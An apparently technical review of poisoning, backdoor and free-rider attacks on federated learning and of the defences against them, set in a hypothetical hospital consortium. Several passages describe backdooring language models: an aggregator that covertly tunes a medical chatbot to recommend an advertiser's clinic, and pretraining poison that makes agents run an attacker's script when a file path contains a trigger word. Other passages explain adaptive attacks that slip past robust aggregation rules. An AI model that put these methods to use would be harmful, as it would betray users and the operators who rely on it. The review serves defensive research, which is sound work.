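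Averaging dilutes a single poisoned update but preserves a change common to all the updates. Suppose ordinary differences in data push ten hospitals' updates for one parameter up or down by as much as 0.05, and poisoned examples add 0.01 to each. No single update looks odd, but the ordinary differences mostly cancel in the average, while the 0.01 remains in full. Zhao and colleagues measured the strength of this common change relative to the rest of the shared update. They found that it rose quickly early in training and then declined, because a model that has learned the backdoor has little left to correct. Their measurement requires knowing which participants have poisoned data, so an aggregator couldn't use it to detect an attack.

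With 10% poisoned examples, the attack's success rate was below 1% when one participant in ten was affected and above 60% when four were. Two of the three defences tested in the paper, Krum and FreqFed, kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants were affected. They failed beyond that point, as expected of rules that rely on the majority. The abstract's description of existing defences as fundamentally ineffective is therefore stronger than the paper's results support.

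### An aggregator that plants a backdoor

The aggregator writes the shared model directly, so it doesn't need to outweigh the other participants, but it lacks data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cloud company that runs the aggregation for a medical chatbot and secretly works with an advertiser. When asked to suggest a clinic, the finished chatbot gives sensible advice and recommends the advertiser's clinic. It behaves normally on other questions.

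The operator follows the protocol during training, then tunes the final model on a small poisoned dataset before releasing it. If the operator did this earlier, later updates from honest participants would probably gradually remove the backdoor. Suitable data is hard to find. Zhu and colleagues compared three sources of data, using another language model to grade the answers out of ten. The honestly trained model scored 7.69.

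| Data for the final tuning | Attack success | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

The backdoor worked without apparent damage to the chatbot only when the attack used the participants' own data, which the operator never receives. But the operator does receive their model updates, which reveal something about the text used to produce them. The attack recovers characteristic words from a sample of these updates and has another language model write similar questions and answers around them. Information leaked by the updates can therefore help plant a backdoor, even if the attack doesn't reconstruct any patient's actual question.

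With four participants and Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 88% to 100% of trigger questions in the main tests. On Qwen3, a model of similar size, the success rate was only 75% to 85% in three of four subject areas when the participants trained all the parameters, so the paper's claim of nearly 100% doesn't hold for every model. In some settings, analysing 5% of the updates was enough for the attack. Secure aggregation should make such analysis harder, but the operator could still alter the final model unless the hospitals received it directly from an attested program that only averaged the updates.

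### Poisoned pretraining text

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining, and then post-train it on smaller, selected datasets. A consortium that pretrains a model together has to accept text from many contributors and probably from the open web. Even careful post-training may not remove the effects of malicious text. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested this on chatbots, with attackers controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data. All the effects it tested survived post-training except an attempt to disable the model's refusals.

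Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, have since tested agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they pretrained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then post-trained them on clean data. The poisoned text was meant to make the models respond to a file path containing the word "anthropic" with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, and a user at the targeted company might type such a path without the attacker's involvement.

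On the largest model, with four billion parameters, the attack succeeded for 92.7% of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the planted command. The rate for a single answer was 50.9%. Counting over 32 answers is defensible because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On ordinary command requests without the trigger, the post-trained models never produced the planted command, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

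The poisoning success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. But individual training runs of the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%, so results from three sizes are weak evidence about much larger models. The way the poison was written mattered even more than size. Documents that stated the association as a fact had a 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for imitation dialogues that demonstrated it. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because ordinary-looking prose is harder to spot than a strange dialogue.

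A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5%, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The prompts with file paths asked to set something up, so downloading a script was a natural response, while the prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks.

Since 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the text, 0.1% corresponds to about half a million. It is unclear how many documents an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) criticise stating the amount of poison as a percentage, because even a small percentage of a very large dataset is more than an attacker could realistically supply. In their experiments, the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. Anthropic, which took part in the work, reports that 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Hu and colleagues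 also tried 250 documents, and after post-training the success rate was zero at every model size they tested. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, their largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Planting a dangerous command that survives full post-training therefore seems to take far more poison than planting a simple backdoor.

### Which attackers are realistic?

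Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, object that much of the research on federated learning assumes very powerful attackers, who control up to 25% of participants. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attacks that poison data and 0.01% for attacks that falsify updates, which require breaking into the phone's software. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each. They add that someone with that much control over other people's phones could simply steal login details.

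Within these limits, they found that even plain averaging trained accurate models, mainly because the server picks so few participants per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of the population is dishonest, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Their figures for plain averaging are less reassuring than their conclusion. On the handwritten characters, the introduction reports that falsified updates lowered accuracy by ten percentage points and poisoned data by two, while the results section reports about two and five. They also score each training run by the highest accuracy it reached, so a model that an attacker ruined later could still score well. This scoring is fair if the operator tests every version and can go back to a good one. With simple defences such as a limit on the size of updates, accuracy fell by at most about one point.

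The critique is convincing for attacks on accuracy across large numbers of phones. It deliberately excludes backdoors, and the eight attackers in the Reddit experiment were exactly 0.01% of the participants. No later study covered here addresses the critique directly, but its main premise is that the attacker must take over many devices, and the newer attacks do not require this.

| Attack | Share the attacker needs | How long it must act | How realistic this is |
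|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled update | One participant | One late round, or several to renew the backdoor | Easy for a consortium member, expensive across phones |
| Contaminated pool | One party in ten, with half its records false | Once, before training | Needs no technical break-in |
| Poison in honest participants' data | No participants, but 2% to 10% of examples | Once, if participants then collect the text | Plausible with public text, though 10% is a lot |
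| Dishonest aggregator | The server | Collects updates during training, then alters the final model | Depends on the operator and on whether it sees individual updates |
| Poisoned pretraining text | About 0.1% of the text for a reliable attack | Once, before training | Hard for an outsider, easy for a large contributor of text |

One dishonest member in a consortium of ten hospitals is 10% of the participants, far above the limits proposed for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in small consortia of this kind. They did not test falsified updates there because they considered them impractical, given that banks and hospitals are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. That argument is reasonable for outside hackers but weaker for a member that wants to cheat, which already controls its own software and may expect to go unidentified.

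## How much protection do robust averaging rules give?

A single hospital can dictate the result of a plain average, so researchers have looked for safer ways to combine updates. Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit what a dishonest minority can achieve without having to identify its members. They are good at stopping crude attacks but much less effective against an attacker who sends plausible updates, and they can exclude an honest hospital whose patients are unusual.

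### How the main rules work

Norm clipping caps the length of each update. The aggregator sets a limit $\tau$, shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction, and then averages as usual:

$$u_k \leftarrow u_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|u_k\|}\right)$$

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The aggregator sorts the ten values that the hospitals propose for a parameter and averages the middle two. A trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately, but it drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

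Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define it for $n$ updates of which $f$ may be dishonest. For each update $u_i$, the aggregator finds the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting $u_i$ itself, and averages the squared distances:

$$s(u_i) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i}\|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those closest updates. Krum takes the single update with the lowest score as the result of the round. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, where $m$ can be as high as $n-f$.

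FLTrust needs a small dataset that the server trusts. The server trains on it in every round to get a reference update $u_0$, and gives each hospital's update a trust score. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe this score as based on cosine similarity, which compares directions:

$$\cos(u_k, u_0) = \frac{u_k \cdot u_0}{\|u_k\|\,\|u_0\|}$$

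The value is 1 for updates that point in the same direction and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions. FLTrust ignores updates with negative values, rescales the others to the length of $u_0$, and averages them using their values as weights.

All these rules need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### The ten updates again

Suppose again that nine hospitals send +0.01 for one parameter and the tenth sends +2.91, the value needed to move the parameter from 0.50 to 0.80. The plain average is +0.30. Clipping at 0.07 reduces the attacker's update to +0.07 and the average to +0.016. The median is +0.01, so the attacker has no effect. Krum gives the same result, because each honest update has a score of 0 and the attacker's score is much higher.

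Real honest updates differ much more than this. Suppose the nine honest updates are evenly spaced from −0.05 to +0.07, with a mean of +0.01 as before. The attacker now sends +0.07, the same value as one of the honest hospitals.

| Rule | Honest updates all +0.01, attacker +2.91 | Honest updates −0.05 to +0.07, attacker +0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.300 | +0.016 |
| Clipping at 0.07 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
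| Median | +0.010 | +0.0175 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | +0.010 | +0.0175 |
| Krum, $f = 1$ | +0.010 | +0.025 |
| Multi-Krum, average of nine | +0.010 | +0.023 |

In the last column, every rule except clipping gives the attacker more influence than the plain average would. The attacker's extra value at the top of the list shifts the median upwards. Multi-Krum does worse because it throws out the honest hospital at −0.05 and keeps the attacker. The rules do limit the attacker's influence, however. With the median, its influence is +0.0175 whether it sends +0.07 or +2.91.

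A pull of 0.0075 per round beyond the honest mean would add up to 0.30 after 40 rounds, although the honest hospitals' updates would probably counteract it as the model got worse. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a known attack that works this way. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates and send $\mu - z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that their updates look normal in any one round.

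The table omits FLTrust because one parameter is too few to test it. With a reference of +0.01, it would return +0.01 in both columns, but in the second column it would give no weight to the four honest hospitals with negative updates.

### What no rule can do

Suppose nine hospitals send values near zero and the tenth sends +0.30. The tenth may be lying, or it may be the only one that treats a rare tumour. The aggregator receives the same ten numbers either way, so a rule that uses only these numbers must return the same answer, which will be wrong in at least one case. Several impossibility proofs formalise this argument.

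Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule $F$ by its worst possible error in a single round, relative to how much the honest updates differ:

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar{u}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i - \bar{u}_S\|^2}$$

$S$ is any group of $n-f$ participants who might be the honest ones, and $\bar{u}_S$ is the mean of their updates. The paper shows that $\kappa^\star$ can be finite only if fewer than half of the participants are dishonest, and that in this case it is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every rule. With one dishonest hospital in ten, this lower bound is 1/8, so the worst-case error is at least 0.35 standard deviations of the honest updates. With four dishonest hospitals in ten, the bound is 2 and the worst-case error is at least 1.4 standard deviations.

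Many practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but until this paper nobody had proved that it was robust. For ten hospitals with one attacker, the paper's formulas put $\kappa^\star$ between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m = 9$. Multi-Krum's guarantee is clearly stronger because its upper limit is lower, but the ranges overlap, so they don't prove that it is better. With four attackers, the upper limits are 17.5 for Krum and 17.3 for Multi-Krum, so the guarantees are almost the same.

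These results concern one round of averaging. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the whole of training. They assume that the gradients $\nabla L_i$ of the honest hospitals $H$ differ from their mean $\nabla L_H$ by a limited amount:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L_H\|^2$$

$G$ limits the disagreement that remains even at the model that suits the honest hospitals best as a group. $B$ limits how fast disagreement grows away from that model. For smooth, bowl-shaped error functions, no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless

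$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then some error $\varepsilon$ remains in the worst case:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}$$

where $\delta = f/n$ is the dishonest share and $\mu$ here measures how strongly the bowl curves. The familiar limit of one half therefore applies only when $B$ is zero. If $B$ is 1, the limit is one third, and ten hospitals can tolerate three attackers but not four. The minimum error with three attackers is 21 times the minimum with one. If $B^2$ is 8, a single dishonest hospital in ten is already too many. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a similar minimum for methods that use a robust aggregator. Training for longer doesn't help, because the missing information is who is honest.

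The one exception is a model large enough to fit every honest hospital's data at once, because $G$ is then zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the honest optimum despite attackers, if $B$ and the share of attackers are small enough. They argue that most realistic models are this large. This seems plausible for hospitals that see different diseases, but not for hospitals whose doctors label the same finding differently, since no model can fit both sets of labels.

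### Honest hospitals with rare cases

Robust averaging rules can damage a model even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest participants, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every participant had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When each participant held only some of the digits, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. According to the paper, models with those lower scores had learned only the two or three most common digits. A cancer model could likewise fail to learn rare tumours and still score well on a test set of mostly common ones.

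An attacker can exploit this by copying an honest participant's update. In the paper's "mimic" attack, five of 25 participants copied the same honest participant, which gave that participant's data too much weight. Digits were equally common this time, but participants still held different digits. Plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, the median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. An aggregator could search for duplicates, but attackers could probably disguise them by adding a little random noise.

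The paper offers two partial remedies. In bucketing, the aggregator averages random pairs of updates before it applies a rule, so the inputs differ less. This raised the median rule's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack. However, one dishonest hospital corrupts the average of its pair, so one attacker in ten becomes one in five. Centred clipping limits how far each update may lie from a guess at the average. It worked better, reaching 98.8% without attackers and 91.5% under the mimic attack, but somebody has to choose the limit, and the right value depends on how much honest updates differ. The proof also covers only up to 10% dishonest participants, or one in a consortium of ten.

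Weighting participants by the error on their data instead of by their updates has the same problem. *FedPCA* (2025) finds that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have higher errors than the rest. Giving them less weight neglects the rare cases, and giving them more weight spreads the wrong labels. Classes that are rare everywhere can also be neglected, even when participants have similar data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports this for the median in a system that detects attacks on computer networks, though it tested only one rule on one dataset. Robust averaging may also weaken a hospital's watermark if the hospital embeds it through unusual updates.

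### Attackers who adapt

Many tests of robust rules use attackers who make no attempt to hide. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, built an attack, CHAMP, that learns from its own rejections. It doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or see anyone else's update. After each round, the attacker examines the new shared model for traces of its backdoor. To do this, it trains six small reference models, three with some poisoned data and three without, and a classifier that learns to tell their outputs apart. The classifier's estimates for recent rounds set the weight $\alpha_t$ in the attacker's next training objective:

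$$L_t = L_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{prox}}$$

$L_{\text{pois}}$ is low when the backdoor works, and $L_{\text{prox}}$ is low when the update resembles an ordinary one. If the backdoor seems to be missing from the shared model, $\alpha_t$ rises and the attacker focuses more on making the update look ordinary. Once the backdoor appears, $\alpha_t$ falls and the attacker focuses more on making the backdoor work.

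The test had ten participants with similar data, and one of them was dishonest. All ten took part in every round. The table shows how often the trigger worked, first with ordinary poisoned data and then with CHAMP, on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and of objects and animals (CIFAR-10).

| Rule | Clothing, ordinary attack | Clothing, CHAMP | Objects, ordinary attack | Objects, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
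| Plain average | 99.2% | not tested | 50.6% | not tested |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |

Krum and Multi-Krum stop the ordinary attack almost completely but give almost no protection against CHAMP. On CIFAR-10, the attacker did better against them than against no defence. This makes sense for Krum, because the update it selects becomes the entire result of the round. The median and the trimmed mean never accept or reject a whole update, so the attacker gets a weaker signal about what worked. They limited the attack better, but the trigger still worked a fifth to a third of the time, which is a serious problem in a cancer detector.

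Across nine defences, McGaughey and colleagues report an average rise in attack success of 47.07 percentage points (written as "47.07%"). Most of the rise comes from five defences, including Krum and Multi-Krum, while two of the others had already failed against the ordinary attack. The figures use whichever of three distance measures worked best against each defence, a choice that an attacker who doesn't know the rule couldn't make. But using one fixed measure, the Huber loss, would have reduced the average rise on CIFAR-10 only from 43 points to about 38. The test did not include FLTrust.

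Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, looked at attackers who want to ruin the model's accuracy and never communicate with one another. Each computes an honest update $u^b$ and then moves it backwards:

$$u^m = u^b - \mu\,\frac{u^b}{\|u^b\|}$$

This time $\mu$ is the size of the push. The attacker estimates it from how far the shared model moved between past rounds, assuming that honest updates differ from one another by about the same amount.

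In the main tests, 20% of participants were dishonest. The next table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for two of the six datasets. For comparison, it includes the older Fang attack, in which the dishonest participants coordinate and know which rule the server uses.

| Rule | Digits, XFED | Digits, Fang | Objects, XFED | Objects, Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
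| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 12.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | not tested | 8.8 | not tested |

FLTrust resisted the attacks best, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever a trusted dataset is available. However, they did not test FLTrust against their one attack tailored to the server's averaging rule, so the recommendation is based only on attackers who did not know FLTrust was in use. Attackers did more damage when they knew that the server was using the median or the trimmed mean.

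FLTrust also depends heavily on its trusted data. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the mix of classes in that data, accuracy on a shopping dataset fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. The ten hospitals would have to build a balanced collection of scans and give it to the server's operator, although they chose federated learning to avoid handing over scans. A hospital with a rare disease would also need cases in that collection, or its updates might appear to point in the wrong direction.

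Mouri and colleagues suggest Multi-Krum when there is no trusted data and fewer than 20% of participants are dishonest. That may be reasonable against attacks on accuracy, but CHAMP planted a backdoor through Multi-Krum with only 10% of participants dishonest. A consortium worried about both accuracy attacks and backdoors could reasonably prefer the median or centred clipping, though neither CHAMP nor XFED was tested against centred clipping.

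Mouri and colleagues also reject the view of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is enough in practice, but their evidence does not settle the dispute for training on phones. Some defences failed when only 5% of participants were attackers, and even that share is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Newer defences and informed attackers

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual reasoning for language models. They observe that honest participants' updates vary widely, while attackers who plant the same backdoor send suspiciously similar ones. Their aggregator links any two participants whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each participant by how many links it has in the resulting network, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. A clustering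 program looks for a group of at least six out of ten participants with similar positions in the network, and the aggregator discards the rest.

With four attackers among ten participants, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest ones, averaged over five kinds of backdoor. FreqFed, an older defence, caught 23% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 52% of honest ones. Zhao and colleagues had found FreqFed effective against a poisoned minority, so its performance evidently depends heavily on the set-up. FedGraph also kept most backdoors below a 10% success rate, but in a task where the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, the rate stayed around 40%. The model made about as many of the same errors without the trigger, so they may have little to do with the backdoor.

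Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about FedGraph would use fewer participants or less poison, which would weaken the backdoor. In their tests with a single attacker, the backdoor succeeded at most 37% of the time under plain averaging and about 1% of the time with FedGraph. However, they did not build an attack against FedGraph itself. An obvious candidate would have several attackers plant the same backdoor while training their updates to differ from one another, much as CHAMP trains its updates to look ordinary. Until someone tries this, the 95.5% figure applies only to attackers who don't know what the aggregator checks for.

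Other recent proposals avoid part of the problem by making stronger assumptions. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the server compare updates with those of at least two participants it knows to be honest, and they assume attackers don't know the aggregation rule. Xiao and colleagues' own method requires a vetted dataset on the server, as FLTrust does. Hospitals might be able to provide either the honest participants or the vetted dataset. Keeping the rule secret is harder, because the hospitals would normally agree on it together and the attacker is one of them.

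In the single-attacker tests, where one participant in ten was dishonest, FedGraph caught the attacker 30% to 40% of the time and flagged roughly one honest participant in nine. On average, about three out of four flagged participants would therefore be honest. According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a wrongly flagged participant can lose its reputation, its payments and its place in later projects. Leaving an update out of one round does a hospital little harm, and an aggregator could do that automatically. Expelling a member on the same evidence would usually punish an honest hospital, so the consortium's agreement should require further proof, such as an inspection of the hospital's data and training logs.

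## How is a participant that contributes nothing detected?

A free-rider's updates stay close to everyone else's, so robust averaging rules usually don't exclude them. In the simplest case, a hospital trains on no scans, sends back the parameters it just received, and still gets the finished cancer detector.

### What the other owners lose

*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves under simplifying assumptions that training with free-riders still converges, on average, to the model that the honest participants would have trained alone. In the one-parameter example, nine hospitals send +0.01 and the free-rider sends 0, so the average is +0.009 instead of +0.01. The parameter moves 10% more slowly but stops in the same place, where the honest hospitals' changes cancel out.

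They also trained models with five honest participants and one, five or 45 free-riders. In a test on Shakespeare's works, final accuracy was similar in all three cases. Training was only slightly slower with five free-riders but extremely slow with 45.

Lost time is probably a smaller harm than giving the free-rider a copy of the model. Fraboni and colleagues point out that a model trained on scarce data can be so valuable that its makers would rather sell its answers through an online service than give anyone a copy. A free-rider with a copy can use the model on its own patients, sell it, and claim a share of the licence income. The honest hospitals agreed to share these rights with parties that contribute, so a party that doesn't contribute has obtained them by deception, however accurate the model is.

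Some free-riders start out intending to train. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) lists changes in budgets, priorities or competition as reasons an organisation might stop training midway. ("Cross-silo" means training among organisations rather than phones.) The contract may require the organisation to continue, but the other parties cannot use it to verify that the training is happening.

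### How a free-rider fakes an update

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, started research on the subject. Their most useful trick for a free-rider is to replay the difference between the last two shared models:

$$u_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$$

A participant that contributes nothing can send back the difference between the last two versions of the shared model, which is the average of what everyone sent in the previous round. Parameters change little from round to round once training is under way, so this replayed update looks much like an honest one and passes a check for lost accuracy.

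Suppose the last round moved the shared parameter from 0.50 to 0.51.

| Form | What the free-rider sends now | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the received model | 0 | An update of exactly zero |
| Random values, or the received model plus noise | A small random number | No resemblance to honest updates |
| Replaying the last difference | +0.01 | Several free-riders send identical updates |
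| Replaying it with noise | +0.01 plus a small random number | A remaining likeness to the last difference |
| Stopping after honest early rounds | Honest updates, then any of the above | A change in behaviour |

### Detection from the updates themselves

One family of detectors looks for statistical traces of faking. Averaging smooths out what is particular to each hospital, so the numbers in a replayed update are often less spread out than those in an honest one. Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, combines this spread with a neural network that compresses each update, reconstructs it, and measures the errors. It picked out one free-rider among 100 participants training a small network on handwritten digits, even when the free-rider added noise. With 20 free-riders, no threshold separated them cleanly from the honest participants. The detector also needs to learn from examples of honest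 behaviour, and in one of Nakamura's settings it failed almost completely.

The server can also test whether participants train at all. In *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), it sends every participant 100 labelled examples per round, to train on after the participant's own data, and checks whether each returned model does unusually well on those examples. When participants had similar data, the detection score against free-riders who return the received model with added noise rose from 0.60 with one pass over the examples to 0.99 with five. The method assumes that free-riders lack the computing power to train on even 100 examples. A hospital with a computer could pass the test by training only on those examples.

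Nakamura studied participants who switch to free-riding. In an older method, from *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022), each participant submits a table of counts. For every parameter in the network's second-to-last layer, the table gives the number of local training steps in which it changed by more than the layer's average. The method adds up each participant's tables over all rounds, so two honest rounds at the start could hide later free-riding.

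Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, judges each round separately. The server knows the last two shared models, so it can work out the table $F_g$ that a replay would produce and compare it with participant $i$'s table $F_i$:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\|F_i - F_g\| + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high $\gamma_i$ suggests a replay. Another score measures how far $F_i$ lies from the other participants' tables, which catches random updates. The method sorts participants into two groups by both scores and flags the more unusual group if at least half its members exceed a threshold on either score.

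In the main tests, ten participants trained honestly for two rounds, and then one of them began to free-ride. Nakamura tried five kinds of fake update on four datasets, with participants' data either similar or different, and measured detection by F1 score, which is 1 when a detector catches every free-rider and flags no one else. S2-WEF averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings. When participants held different mixtures of pictures, it scored 0.98 against plain replays, while the older method scored 0 even when it didn't add up the tables.

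All 40 settings included a free-rider. In tests without one, S2-WEF wrongly flagged participants 8.8% of the time on income records and 9.7% on pictures. With ten honest hospitals, that would be nearly one false flag per round. Leaving out the flagged updates hardly changed the model's accuracy, so the method seems safe for filtering a single round. Before accusing anyone, a consortium should count flags over many rounds, since S2-WEF flagged a real free-rider in nearly every round, but an honest hospital with unusual data could also be flagged repeatedly. In the worst setting, most of the damage came from one run in five, in which an honest participant's table happened to resemble a replay.

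### Estimating what each participant added

The other family of detectors tries to measure each participant's contribution, on the reasoning that a free-rider's should be zero. The standard measure is the Shapley value, the method for dividing income that averages what a participant adds over all possible orders of joining. If $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained by group $S$ and there are $n$ participants, participant $i$'s Shapley value is

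$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all participants. The sum covers every group that $i$ could join, and the denominator gives each group size equal weight.

In the income example, hospital A's own model would earn 60, hospital B's would earn 40 and their joint model would earn 120. If hospital C joins but contributes nothing, no model earns more with C than without it. The table shows how much each hospital adds for each order in which the three can join.

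| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 0 |

Under the Shapley value, a participant C that contributes nothing gets nothing, and A and B get what they would have got without C. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this property "no-free-riders". The Shapley value is the only measure that has this property and also gives equal contributors equal shares, divides the whole value among the participants, and, when the value is a sum of separate parts, gives each participant the sum of their shares of those parts.

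Calculating each participant's contribution exactly requires a trained model for every possible group of participants. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) says this is impossible in practice for more than about 20 participants, who form over a million groups. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) avoids the retraining by dividing each round's improvement among the participants in that round. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) warns that the result may be unfair, because a participant that the server picks early, when accuracy rises fastest, could receive more credit than an equally useful one picked later. Recasens and colleagues note that approximations are also better at ranking participants than at identifying a contribution of exactly zero.

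### Contribution from gradient entropy

Some methods estimate contributions from the updates alone, without test data. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, look at the update to the last layer, a matrix $M$ with one row per class. They compute the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$, which measure how strongly the update acts in different directions, and scale them to sum to 1. The entropy of the resulting shares $p_j$ is

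$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

An update that acts equally in four directions has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, and one that acts in a single direction has an entropy of 0. Late in training, these directions roughly match the classes, so a hospital that sees many kinds of tumour should score higher than one that sees a single kind. Entropy is less informative when hospitals differ only in their number of scans, so a second version also measures how well each update agrees with the shared update for each class, as the older method ShapFed does.

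The study compared these scores with the accuracy that each participant reached by training alone. The combined version's scores had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.97 with that accuracy on two image datasets divided unevenly among five participants. On data already divided by source, the correlation was 0.86 for skin images from six centres but only 0.40 for handwriting from 100 participants. ShapFed did slightly better on both, at 0.92 and 0.41, so the evidence favouring entropy comes mainly from artificial splits.

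The accuracy of a model that a participant trains by itself is also a questionable measure of its contribution. A hospital that sees only one rare type of tumour would train a poor model on its own, yet it may add more to the joint model than a tenth general hospital would.

In the free-rider test, one of five participants had very little data and duplicated it to match the average size of the others' datasets. The method usually detected this participant from the middle of training onwards, with more misses and some false alarms early on. Ukaye and colleagues did not test faked updates, reasoning that a participant that doesn't train can be detected by the size of its update. This works if the participant returns the shared model unchanged, but a free-rider can also send random numbers scaled to any size. By the formula, a random update should have nearly the highest possible entropy, because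 it acts about equally in all directions. A replayed update should score well on both measures, since it is an average over everyone's classes and closely resembles the shared update.

### Free-riders and holders of rare classes

Methods that reward similarity to the average may mistake a specialist hospital for a free-rider. Researchers call a participant with rare classes a "Maverick". Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, designed their method, CELM, to tell the two apart. For each participant's model and each class, the server starts from a random image and adjusts it over 200 steps to make the model's score for that class as high as possible. A model trained on many examples of a class should reach a high score. The server subtracts a baseline taken from the shared model, sets negative results to zero,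 and calls the result $q_{i,c}$ for participant $i$ and class $c$. With $K$ classes, the participant's contribution is its average share of the evidence:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{q_{i,c}}{\sum_j q_{j,c}}$$

Suppose there are three kinds of tumour, two common and one rare. Hospitals A and B see both common kinds, C sees only the rare kind, and D sees only one common kind. If each hospital has equally strong evidence for every kind it sees, C has all the evidence for one kind and scores 0.33. D has a third of the evidence for one kind and scores 0.11. A and B score 0.28 each.

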